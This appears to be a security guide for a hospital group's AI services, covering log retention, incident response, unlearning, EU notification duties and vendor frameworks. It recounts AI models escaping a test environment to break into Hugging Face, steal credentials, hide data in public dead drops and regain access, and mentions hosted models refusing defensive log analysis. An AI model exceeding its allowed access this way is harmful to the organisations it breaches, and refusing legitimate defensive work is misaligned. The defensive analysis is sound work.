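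Anthropic's classifier works in two stages, and a second test can remove most false alerts. Suppose that, among the users flagged by the first test in the example, a second test confirms 90% of the attackers and wrongly confirms 5% of the honest users. About 8 real alerts and 5 false ones then remain. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both react to heavy use, both will flag the same busy nurse. The hospital would do better to combine the test for similar photographs with the one for names from other wards.

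The hospital's smaller scale also makes the problem easier. If each of the 3,000 staff accounts is checked once a week, a 0.1% false-positive rate produces about three false alerts a week, which one person can investigate.

The likely share of false alerts should determine what the service does automatically. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. In the example, about 100 of the 109 accounts that received altered answers would belong to honest users. A hospital can't risk giving those users an altered patient name or discharge letter. It can instead ask the user to log in again with a hardware key, slow the account down, and have someone phone the ward.

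### When the log itself leaks

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz examined DeepSeek's public internet addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, with users' chats and API keys in plain text. Fortune (2025) reported the discovery on 31 January, so these entries had accumulated in less than four weeks.

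The open database gave visitors full control over its contents. Depending on its settings, it might also have let them read passwords and files on the server. Wiz listed what the database held but says it ran no queries more intrusive than that. DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz reported the exposure. Wiz did not report whether anyone else had found it first.

An intruder who finds such a log doesn't need model inversion to get private data. The hospital's log could contain photographs of current patients, doctors' notes and finished letters, including the names that the group removed from the training data. Private training wouldn't protect any of this, and neither would a trusted execution environment if the program inside it copied prompts to an ordinary log outside.

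The DeepSeek database was reachable on two unusual ports, which a scan of every port would have found. The hospital's scans therefore have to include the machines that store logs.

A provider can't always know what its logs contain. The Free Press Journal reports that, according to Anthropic, Chinese companies relayed their customers' conversations to Claude, including working credentials for a Russian government database and material from a Chinese police case system. The people who wrote those messages didn't know they would reach Anthropic's servers.

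### Keeping enough to investigate

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends both monitoring how people use a model and limiting what an organisation stores and for how long. These aims conflict because keeping logs for longer improves the chance of spotting a slow attack but also leaves more data for an intruder to steal.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and also requires appropriate security. It doesn't specify how long to keep security logs, so the group has to justify the period it chooses.

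Some customers of commercial models sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider agrees not to keep prompts and answers once it has responded. This prevents a leak like DeepSeek's, but it stops the provider from comparing today's prompts with last week's. The provider can still check each request as it arrives and may keep counts. The hospital should ask whether such a contract covers error logs, backups and messages flagged for abuse, and it must itself keep any records it will need.

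Most of the tests above work without readable content. To count how often an account gets a certain name, the group needs only a code that is the same each time that name appears. An ordinary hash isn't safe for this, because an intruder could hash all 1,000 enrolled names and compare the results with the logged codes. The intruder could also try all billion nine-digit record numbers within minutes. An intruder can't compute a keyed hash without its secret key, which the group should keep on a different machine from the logs. The GDPR still treats these codes as personal data, because someone with the key can link them to patients.

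The same method works for text. If the server stores a keyed hash of each 50-token stretch of a prompt, the group can see that an account keeps sending the same opening, even though the group can't read it. The hashes only reveal exact matches, so an attacker can avoid detection by changing a word in each stretch.

The periods here are a reasonable starting point, not a legal standard.

| Record | How long to keep it | Who can read it |
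|---|---|---|
| Photographs, notes and letters | Not at all by default; seven days, encrypted, for an account under investigation | Two people together |
| Face vectors for the similarity test | 24 hours, only in the protected server's memory | The detection program |
| Time, account, device, message size, top score and keyed hashes | 90 days | Security team |
| Daily totals for each account and each keyed name | One year | Security team |
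| Machine events | One year | Security team |

If OpenAI had kept only a week of records, then on the day it finished its response it could still have seen the surge of 24 and 25 July, but not the activity from the start of the month. Ninety days of records would cover nearly all of the Alibaba campaign. The daily totals need to be kept for a full year because an attacker who stays within a nurse's query limit could take more than six months to reconstruct one face.

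The face vectors need the shortest retention period because an attacker may be able to reconstruct faces from them. An attacker could avoid the similarity test by waiting a day between batches, but the yearly totals would still show an unusual number of answers naming one person.

The people who run the models shouldn't be able to read or delete the logs, and those who read the logs shouldn't hold the key to the hashes. If an alert justifies looking at a patient's name or a letter, two people should approve the access, and the system should record their approval. The group also needs to keep patient data out of its machine events, since error messages often include the input that caused the error.

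## Responding to an intrusion, and deciding who is responsible

When the hospital group's monitoring raises a genuine alert, somebody has to decide within minutes what to switch off. Later, the group has to work out what the intruder took and whom to tell. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is an unusually well-documented example. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that the intruder was a group of OpenAI models that had left a test environment. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline.

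### Five days in July

Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. The first was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The IT company noze gives the daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
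|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base on an outside machine |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for targets |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's production systems and moving between clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network; reaching source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and trying to keep access, until Hugging Face cut the connection |

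The models got in through the programs that process uploaded datasets, using the kind of loader flaws that isolated loading is meant to contain. There they collected cloud and cluster credentials, which they used to enter other clusters (groups of machines managed together). According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from one worker program to administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours.

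Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, separates what the models read from what they changed and what reached the public:

| What was at risk | What Hugging Face reported |
|---|---|
| Customer content | The models opened five datasets, apparently connected with the test they were taking |
| Customer records | They read operational data about searches on the dataset server |
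| Internal database | They read it, but investigators found no bulk copying and no changes from the machines they examined |
| Credentials | They opened one stored object containing 136 keys; access controls refused 84 other operations on credential and key stores |
| Source code | They reached a few repositories and gained permission to change them, but no unauthorised change shipped |
| Public models and software packages | Investigators found no tampering |

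The damage was limited partly because of the intruder's goal. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that every destructive cloud command had run in a mode that only simulates the result. A criminal with the same access might have deleted the data or demanded a ransom.

According to OpenAI's records, the models copied a 16 MB private archive into a public dataset in five encrypted pieces and downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Both files related to a security benchmark, so they may belong to the five datasets that Hugging Face had already counted.

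An outside company also found some of the material. SC Media's sponsored article *Dead drops in public* describes 544 objects that the models had left in two public repositories. The company retrieved 510 of them, including largely intact copied files. After a theft, the hospital should search public sites for its data and ask the hosts to remove it, but others may already have copies.

### An alert that paged nobody

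Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals, detected the attack. According to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, the system didn't raise the alert's severity or page the on-call team, which delayed the response. The busiest day was a Saturday, when the attacking models averaged more than five actions a minute. At that rate, a four-hour delay allows almost 1,300 more actions. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

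Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, 12 days before the first action in Hugging Face's timeline. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the warning but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

The hospital can leave less to judgement by listing the events that require a shutdown, such as the inference server opening a command shell or its key appearing on another machine. When one of these occurs, the duty officer disconnects the machine before investigating. This rule suits alerts about machines but not alerts about doctors' queries, because most query alerts will be false.

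### Replacing credentials and rebuilding machines

One of the stolen credentials gave administrator access to several clusters because a shared account had far too many rights. noze considers this mistake more important than any of the unknown software flaws the models used. Besides giving each program its own account, the hospital should regularly list every account with administrator rights. It can also plant decoy credentials that no real program uses, so any attempt to use one is a reliable sign of an intruder. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends decoys because AI agents can't easily tell them from real credentials.

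The models had encoded much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding it. Replacing only the credentials found in the first search would have left most of the stolen ones working. The hospital should therefore replace every credential that an affected machine could read, whether or not the logs show that anyone took it.

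Signing keys are the first credentials to replace, because anyone who holds one can keep making new login tokens after the old ones expire. This happened in OpenAI's own research environment on 19 July, when models in a separate test run found signing-key material left behind by the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because stray benchmark code looked just like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding a machine is often quicker than proving it's clean. The hospital can rebuild safely only if it keeps approved images, with recorded hashes, in storage that can't be accessed with production credentials.

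### When hosted models refuse to help

Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from the logs. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because the logs contained many real attack commands. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so no stolen credentials left the company during the analysis. The work took hours instead of the usual days.

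OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models. The hospital could apply for such access in advance, but its logs may contain patients' names as well as passwords, which is another reason to use a local model. The hospital should choose a local model now and test it on recorded attacks. The model needs its own isolated machine, and people must check its conclusions against the original logs.

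These lessons suggest the following timetable for the hospital. The deadlines are matters of judgement, apart from the 72 hours, which EU law sets.

| Time after the alert | Action | Named owner |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Disconnect the machine but leave it switched on, so that its memory survives as evidence | Duty security officer |
| 1 hour | Tell wards to identify patients by other means and write letters themselves | Clinical lead |
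| 4 hours | Replace signing keys and administrator credentials; call the cloud company's emergency contact | Head of infrastructure |
| 24 hours | Replace all other exposed credentials; compare the weights, programs and training data with their recorded hashes | Head of infrastructure and model owner |
| 72 hours from learning of a personal data breach | Report to the data protection authority | Data protection officer |
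| Before restarting | Rebuild from approved images and repeat the server checks | Head of infrastructure |

Each owner needs a deputy, and the duty officer needs written permission to shut down either service without calling a manager. Replacing credentials before disconnecting the intruder could let the intruder steal the new ones too.

### When the leak is in the model

A patient can't change her face or medical history the way a hospital can change a stolen password. Suppose the letters model outputs part of a real discharge letter, and a researcher emails it to the group. There may be no intruder to remove, and replacing every password won't make the model any less likely to produce the letter again. The group has three remedies.

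**Withdrawal** means taking the model out of service and deleting or locking away every copy. It works immediately if the group can find them all. OpenAI had to withdraw the research models involved in the intrusion. It reported that it had shut down the model family and locked its weights by 23 July, then found another saved version, which it shut down on 29 July. The hospital has to look for backups, compressed versions, add-ons from fine-tuning, and any other models trained on the withdrawn model's output.

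**Retraining** means fine-tuning again without the letter, starting from a model that was never trained on it. This removes the letter's influence completely, although another letter may contain the same details. The original training method probably caused the model to memorise other letters too, so the group should also correct the cause, for example by removing duplicates or training with differential privacy, and repeat the release test.

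**Unlearning** means changing an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain records. One version makes retraining cheaper. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues divide the training data into S separate parts, train a model on each, and combine the models' answers. Deleting one patient's records then means retraining only one of the S models. If k patients at random ask for deletion together, and each patient's records are in one part, the expected number of models to retrain is

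S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ)

When the letters are split into 20 parts, one request affects one model, but 20 requests affect about 13. Each model also learns from only one part, and running 20 language models for every answer is expensive.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished weights instead. A common method continues training to minimise

L_keep − λ · L_forget

where L_keep is the loss on the letters the model should retain, L_forget is the loss on those it should forget, and λ sets the balance. This makes the model less likely to write the unwanted letters, but doesn't prove that the information has gone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, studied methods that also try to preserve a model's usefulness. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After compression to four bits per weight, which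 many developers use to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

The hospital could test an unlearned model by comparing the removed letters with letters from the patients it set aside before training. The model should be about as likely to reproduce a removed letter as a similar letter it was never trained on. If it is much less likely to reproduce the removed letter, the unlearning has gone too far and may itself reveal which letter the group removed. The group should repeat the test after compressing the model and after a little more fine-tuning.

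| Remedy | How soon it helps | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | At once | All access through the hospital's service | Staff lose the service; forgotten copies may remain |
| Retraining | After training and testing | Everything the model learned from the deleted records | Computing cost; the same details may be in other records |
| Approximate unlearning | Sooner than retraining for a very large model | Some or most of the model's tendency to repeat the records | No proof of removal; the text may come back |

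The hospital's best course is to withdraw the model at once and retrain it, because fine-tuning a model of modest size costs little compared with a leak of patient data. Unlearning makes more sense for a company whose model took months to train. Strong differential privacy for each patient also reduces the need for unlearning.

Deletion is much easier if the face service uses a network trained on public photographs, because staff can remove an enrolled person by deleting her stored list of numbers, without changing the network. But none of these remedies affects stolen copies of the weights or answers that users have saved.

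### Dividing the work with providers

Several organisations controlled parts of the systems involved in the July intrusion. OpenAI ran the test, and Hugging Face ran the dataset programs and the over-privileged account. The models also used a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online without a login. Modal said that neither its platform nor the separation between its customers was breached. Dubach proposes assigning each security control to whoever can operate it, so the hospital's responsibilities would differ for each kind of service.

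| Task | The hospital's own model on rented machines | A commercial model used through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware and separation between customers | Cloud company | Model provider and its cloud company |
| Updates to the model server | Hospital | Model provider |
| Staff accounts and access keys | Hospital | Hospital |
| Leaks of training data through answers | Hospital | Model provider, except for data the hospital supplied for fine-tuning, where both have a part |
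| Logs | Hospital for its programs; cloud company for the host | Model provider; hospital for its own gateway |
| Deciding whether to tell patients | Hospital | Hospital |

The contract should turn this split into specific duties:

- **Notice.** The provider tells the hospital within 24 hours of suspecting an intrusion, and both sides keep an emergency contact who answers at weekends.
- **Evidence.** The provider keeps relevant logs for at least 90 days, preserves them after an alert and hands them over on request.
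- **Learned data.** The provider doesn't train on the hospital's data without written permission. If it does train on the data, it keeps a list of every resulting model and withdraws them on request.
- **Deletion.** At the end of the contract, the provider deletes data, weights and backups by a stated date.
- **Testing.** The hospital may run its cache and leakage tests against the service.

Investigators can use evidence from another organisation to answer questions that their own logs can't. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its models had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Together, these matches showed that the two companies were probably investigating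 the same incident.

A contract can't settle every question of blame. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists liability for autonomous agents among the unresolved issues. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against breaking into computers, and compares the case with the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that got out of control. But the main offences in the Act require intent or knowledge. Robert Morris released his program on purpose, whereas according to the published accounts, no person directed the attack on Hugging Face.

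EU law is clearer about harm to patients. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, if the hospital and its cloud company are both responsible for the same damage, a patient can claim the full amount from either. Their contract determines only how they divide the cost afterwards.

The group should practise at least two incidents a year. In one, a stolen credential appears on a Saturday night, and the group measures how long staff take to disconnect the server and replace its keys. Hatagale suggests replaying the recorded attack on Hugging Face and counting how many actions the attacker takes before the defender's alarms go off. In the other exercise, an outsider sends in a letter that the model produced. Staff must then find every copy of the model, identify the patient and decide whom to notify. The cloud company should take part in both exercises so that staff can check that its emergency number works.

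### Whom to notify, and when

Under the GDPR, the hospital is a controller because it decides why and how to use the patients' data, and the cloud company is a processor because it handles the data on the hospital's behalf. The hospital may also have duties under the EU AI Act and NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law that covers many healthcare providers.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
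| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Processor | Controller | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller | Affected people | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Covered organisations, after a significant incident | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month after that notice |
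| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, after a serious incident | Market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | EU AI Office | Without undue delay |

The 72 hours include weekends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and dropping the duty to report lower-risk breaches, but the hospital should plan for 72 hours unless that change has taken effect.

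Under the AI Act, an organisation that builds a system for its own use is the provider, so the hospital would be the provider of its face classifier. The classifier may count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes some systems that identify people by their faces. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for listed systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The Article 73 duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably won't affect the hospital before December 2027. The GDPR already applies to both services.

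A leak through the model's answers can be a personal data breach even if nobody broke into a server, because the GDPR's definition includes unauthorised disclosure. A stolen weights file is harder to classify, because it depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. A model that failed its release test clearly doesn't qualify, and one that passed may not either, since a stronger attack could still succeed. The group should therefore treat the theft of readable weights as a breach. If the thief took only an encrypted file and not the key, the hospital generally doesn't have to tell patients.

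The first report doesn't have to be complete, because the GDPR allows the hospital to supply information in stages. Hugging Face published its first notice three days after cutting off the intruder, while it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It later corrected its account of how long the campaign lasted and what the five datasets contained. The hospital's first report should likewise separate what staff have confirmed from what they still don't know, and later versions should give the date and reason for each correction.

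## How vendor security frameworks differ in coverage

A hospital group that rents a platform for its data and models will probably receive a security framework with it. In this kind of document, the vendor lists threats to AI systems and recommends controls against them. It can give a team without AI specialists a sensible place to start, but a long list of controls may include none that stops a particular attack. The group can check any entry with four questions:

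1. Does the vendor name the threat?
2. Does the vendor define it correctly?
3. Would at least one of the controls stop or slow the attack?
4. Does the vendor explain how to test that control?

Snowflake's 2024 white paper covers 19 threats at about a page each, with example attacks and suggested remedies. Databricks, a competing data platform, released version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025. It lists 62 risks across 12 parts of an AI system and matches each to numbered controls. Both documents include model inversion.

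### Nine remedies for inversion

Snowflake defines inversion as reverse-engineering a trained model to extract sensitive information about its training data. In its example, an attacker sends crafted queries to a mortgage scoring system and studies the probabilities or decision boundaries. The example covers both attacks that use confidence scores and attacks that use only labels.

Each entry also has a "trigger", the condition under which the threat applies. For inversion, the trigger is that someone can send inputs and see the responses. This leaves out inversion attacks on stolen weights, which don't require querying the service.

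The entry has nine remedies. Two restrict who can reach the model and its predictions, two check the inputs, one logs all inputs and outputs, and four keep the model accurate, for example by comparing its predictions with the truth and retraining it on new data. Most would do little to protect the face classifier. A nurse's account passes the access checks, and the faces an inversion attack sends would pass the input checks. Monitoring accuracy doesn't help because the attack leaves the model unchanged, and retraining on newly enrolled people would expose more faces.

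Logging can reveal an attack, but only if somebody looks for the right pattern. Limiting access to predictions could mean hiding the confidence scores, but Snowflake doesn't explain what to limit. It also doesn't suggest trying to reconstruct a face from the model before release, so the entry fails the fourth question completely.

### Remedies under other headings

Snowflake's white paper recommends differential privacy under four threats (training data leakage, privacy, model stealing and customers sharing machines) but not under model inversion. Snowflake claims that the added noise makes a stolen model harder to reconstruct, although NIST says differential privacy gives no guarantee against model theft. None of the four entries mentions ε, δ or the choice between protecting one record and protecting one person. A supplier could therefore follow the advice with an ε in the millions, which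 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee.

The entry on training data leakage mixes up two meanings of "leakage". One remedy is to prepare the training and test data separately and evaluate the model on the test set. This prevents what statisticians call data leakage, where information from the test set gets into training and makes a model look more accurate than it is. It doesn't stop the letters model from repeating a discharge letter from its training data.

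Snowflake's framework has no separate entry for membership inference. It describes the attack under "Privacy", where its example is an attacker who works out whether a medical model was trained on a patient's data. The description doesn't use the term "membership inference", so a search for it would miss the passage.

Two other threats are described well, but the recommended remedies don't match them. The entry on shared machines, for example, warns that one customer might steal another's data. It recommends encryption, differential privacy, resource monitoring and two ways of training on data that stays with its owners, but not putting customers in separate virtual machines.

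The entry on exposed inputs describes the timing attack on a speech recogniser, then recommends current encryption standards, logins and encrypted WebSocket connections. None of these hides the size or timing of messages, and the entry doesn't mention padding.

Snowflake's infrastructure entry names three common programs: Kafka, which passes messages between systems; Hadoop, which stores and processes data across many machines; and Flink, which processes data as it arrives. The hospital's training pipeline might use any of them. Snowflake's recommendations of patching, restricted permissions, encryption, penetration tests, monitoring and staff training are sound. But a team that patched only Kafka, Hadoop and Flink would have missed the flaws in vLLM, Ollama and Transformers.

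The summary tables for three entries (shared machines, infrastructure and self-hosted models) all mislabel the threat as distributed denial of service, an attack that floods a service with requests. Anyone who copied those tables into a risk register would leave out the three threats that the entries cover.

### Fourteen controls for inversion

Databricks lists model inversion twice, as risk 8.4 under model management and as risk 9.2 under requests to a running model. Risk 8.4 has 10 controls and risk 9.2 has 13. Nine appear under both, so there are 14 distinct controls, which the table sorts by what they do.

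| What the controls do | Number in 8.4 | Number in 9.2 | Effect on someone attacking the face classifier from a valid account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide who can connect and what they can open | 7 | 7 | None, as long as the attacker stays within the account's permissions |
| Encrypt the model in storage and transit | 1 | 1 | None, because the server decrypts it to answer |
| Limit queries or answers | 1 | 2 | Slow the attack, and may hide the scores |
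| Record activity | 1 | 1 | Can reveal the attack |
| Filter prompts and answers | 0 | 1 | Little, because the filters are designed for text |
| Protect stored embeddings | 0 | 1 | None |

The seven access controls are still worth having because they reduce the number of people who could try an attack and make stolen accounts harder to use. But half of the list has no effect on a nurse who misuses her own login.

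The order of the controls can also mislead readers. Databricks says it ranks them by priority, from perimeter security to data security, but both inversion entries list them in numerical order. The first control that would slow an authorised attacker, number 32, is listed ninth. Its title refers to managing language model providers, so a team with a face classifier might skip it, even though it also offers rate limits for other kinds of model.

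The most useful advice, to return the minimum information that users need, appears only in the second entry, so a team that stopped reading at 8.4 would miss it. The full description of control 32 covers a shared gateway, stored access keys and rate limits, but gives no setting for hiding confidence scores.

In entry 9.2, Databricks also combines inversion with copying a model, although the two attacks need different defences. It labels both "functional extraction" and attributes the term to MITRE, but MITRE's catalogue has a separate entry for copying a model through its answers. Databricks lists copying again under model theft, as risk 8.2.

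### No private training in Databricks 2.0

The Databricks white paper does not mention differential privacy in any of its 62 risk entries or its numbered controls. The company was evidently aware of the technique, because the paper's reading list includes NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which covers it. The glossary defines "data privacy" as attacks that extract sensitive information about training data, rather than as protection against them.

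The gap is clearest in entry 9.5, on membership inference. Databricks correctly explains that attackers can train shadow models or study a model's prediction scores. It then lists 15 controls, more than for either inversion entry. One is to give models aliases, tags and annotations, which help staff track versions but don't change what the model reveals. Another is to evaluate models with custom metrics. The hospital could use that feature to run a membership test, but would have to design the test itself.

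Entry 9.8 covers language models that make false statements or leak sensitive data. Two of its six controls are fine-tuning and pretraining a model on the customer's own data. This may reduce false statements, but if the data consists of discharge letters, the model could memorise them, which could increase the risk of a leak.

Databricks covers deletion better than Snowflake. Entry 1.8 warns that developers often can't remove a record's influence from a trained model, and recommends deleting the record and retraining. The data platform can also remove a deleted record from a table's history, so that restoring an old version doesn't bring it back. The Snowflake white paper has no comparable procedure.

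### Coverage of nine safeguards

The next table compares what the two vendors recommend.

| Safeguard | Snowflake, 2024 | Databricks, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Private training | Differential privacy under four threats, but not under inversion; no values of ε or δ | Nothing in the risk entries or controls |
| Leak testing | General security tests; no test for reconstruction, membership or memorised text | Red teaming and custom metrics; no specific test for any of the three |
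| Output limits | Limited access to predictions, without details | Minimum necessary information, rate limits and filters for personal details |
| Loader safety | Supplier checks, signatures and malware scans | Malware scans, isolation, library controls and limits on outgoing connections |
| Tenant isolation | An entry for the threat, but no control that separates customers' machines | Dedicated virtual machines, but no entry for the threat |
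| Side channels | A timing attack, with encryption as the remedy | Out of scope |
| Confidential computing | A brief mention of secure enclaves; nothing on attestation | Nothing in the controls, which encrypt data only in storage and transit |
| Request logging | All inputs and outputs; no storage period | Automatic tables of requests and answers, with access controls; no storage period |
| Incident response | A brief mention under backdoored models | The vendor's own plan and round-the-clock team; little about the customer's |

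Databricks is strongest on loader safety. It tells customers to treat outside models as untrusted code, much like executable files. Its egress control can block all outgoing connections except those on an approved list, and closes the direct route to cloud storage. A log-only mode records what the rules would have blocked, so staff can test them safely. Databricks passes all four questions, although it doesn't tell customers to prefer weights formats that can't run code.

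Snowflake explains the danger of weak tenant isolation but gives no suitable control. Databricks lists dedicated virtual machines, but as protection against malicious models and inputs, not against other customers. A shorter overview on Databricks' website recommends "container isolation" for the same part of the system. Containers are a weaker barrier than virtual machines, so the hospital should ask Databricks which one separates its models from other customers'. Neither vendor discusses prompt caches that customers share.

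Databricks excludes side channels and Rowhammer from its security framework as "nascent" risks, and says it may reconsider if they become material. The exclusion was easier to defend in February 2025, before researchers published GPUThor and Whisper Leak.

Databricks suggests using recorded requests to build the next training set, check quality, find faults and correct labels. The first use needs care in a hospital. If the group trained its next model on requests to the letters service, that model might memorise notes about current patients. Databricks doesn't list detecting attacks among the main uses of these logs, though it does recommend them in its entries on model inversion.

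Databricks describes a formal incident response plan, staff on call every day of the year and more than 9 terabytes of audit logs a day. The plan has a category for incidents that affect training data, models or personal data. Databricks staff have no access to customers' systems by default. Customers can refuse them temporary access, and their own logs record what staff do there. These details are useful in a contract, but they don't help the hospital decide when to withdraw a leaking model or what to tell patients.

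The availability of a control can depend on the cloud provider. Of the 13 controls for risk 9.2, Databricks marks three as not applicable on Google's cloud: request tables, text filters and secure storage for embeddings. It marks egress control the same way. These listings are from 2025, so a hospital on Google's cloud should check whether they have changed.

### What the 2026 agent extension added

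Databricks extended its framework in 2026 to cover agents, which are AI systems that choose and use tools to complete a task. The extension adds a thirteenth part with 35 risks. Fifteen concern the agent itself, including its memory and planning. The other 20 concern the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and are split evenly between the tool's side and the agent's.

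The Databricks framework now has 97 risks and 73 controls. One passage refers to seven new controls, but they are numbered 68 to 73, which makes six. The 2025 white paper also stops at control 64, although Databricks now counts 67 in that version. The group should use the current spreadsheet that accompanies the framework, not an old copy of the white paper.

The central idea is that an agent becomes dangerous when it can read private information, receive untrusted input and take actions. In the worked example, an employee asks an agent about sales and adds a question about executive pay. The agent has access to both the sales data and restricted personnel data, so it works as designed and answers both questions, even though the employee has no right to see the pay figures.

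Databricks argues that removing any one of the three conditions reduces the risk, but in this example the remedies aren't equally reliable. The untrusted input is an ordinary question, so a filter could miss it if the employee phrased it differently. A person who approves each step might overlook the problem. Letting the agent open only what the employee is allowed to open is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how the question is worded.

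If the hospital let its letters model search old records, it would need that rule so that each search ran with the permissions of the doctor who asked. But the new risks all concern agents, so the extension doesn't add the missing advice on private training.

### Checking a framework against outside sources

Comparing vendor frameworks with guidance from organisations that don't sell a data platform can reveal mistakes that are hard to see within one framework, as comparison with NIST and MITRE did for model stealing. It can also reveal omissions, such as the OWASP AI Exchange's recommendation to limit what an organisation stores, which is missing from both vendors' logging advice.

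Microsoft's guide to threat modelling lists the main attacks on models separately, so it is a better starting list than either framework here. Google's four groups of things to protect help a team check that each part of its system has an owner.

Databricks provides a spreadsheet that maps its risks and controls to outside standards, including those of MITRE, OWASP, NIST, ISO and HITRUST. This can save an auditor a lot of time, but a mapping shows only that two documents cover the same subject, not that the control works. Their definitions may also differ, as they do even within HITRUST's draft.

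### Products, incentives and controls that customers can switch on

Databricks says its controls apply to any platform, but it describes most of them through its own products, which it has an obvious reason to recommend. It credits at least 15 controls to Unity Catalog, its product for managing permissions and tracking data and models. This helps explain why permissions appear under so many threats, including some they barely affect.

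Commercial interest only partly explains the differences in coverage. Databricks argues that real attackers mostly use simple methods, and that breaking into the software around a model is often easier than attacking the model itself. DeepSeek's publicly exposed database and the thousands of model servers that require no login support that view. A hospital that lacks multifactor authentication should add it before spending months on privacy-preserving training.

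Snowflake's products explain less of what its white paper leaves out. The paper lists federated learning (training on data that stays on separate devices) and homomorphic encryption among its remedies without naming a product or setting for either. It covers 19 threats in about 20 pages, and the lack of space may explain more of the gaps than any sales motive.

Databricks could reply that customers need controls they can switch on rather than a list of research topics. This is a strong argument for much of its framework, which labels each control by how much work it takes. Of the 14 controls for inversion, three are on by default, six need a setting and five need the customer to build or configure something larger. Databricks also offers a free tool that compares a customer's settings with its recommendations. This is useful for routine checks, but settings don't always match what a running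 server does, as the vLLM flaw showed.

The same argument doesn't justify leaving out private training. No vendor can enable it alone, because the hospital has to choose ε and decide whether to protect each letter or each patient, but Databricks includes other controls that require work by the customer. Control 27 is to pretrain a language model, which is a far larger project than fine-tuning one privately. Control 61 is to train staff in AI security, which isn't a product setting, and the white paper doesn't link it to any risk. Databricks could have listed private training too, with a warning that it can reduce accuracy.

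Before signing a contract, the group can ask the vendor what would stop a nurse who has a valid account and stays within her daily limit from reconstructing an enrolled person's face. The vendor should name the control and show a test of it against a current attack. If the vendor offers only logins, permissions and encryption, the hospital will have to provide the private training, output limits and release tests itself.
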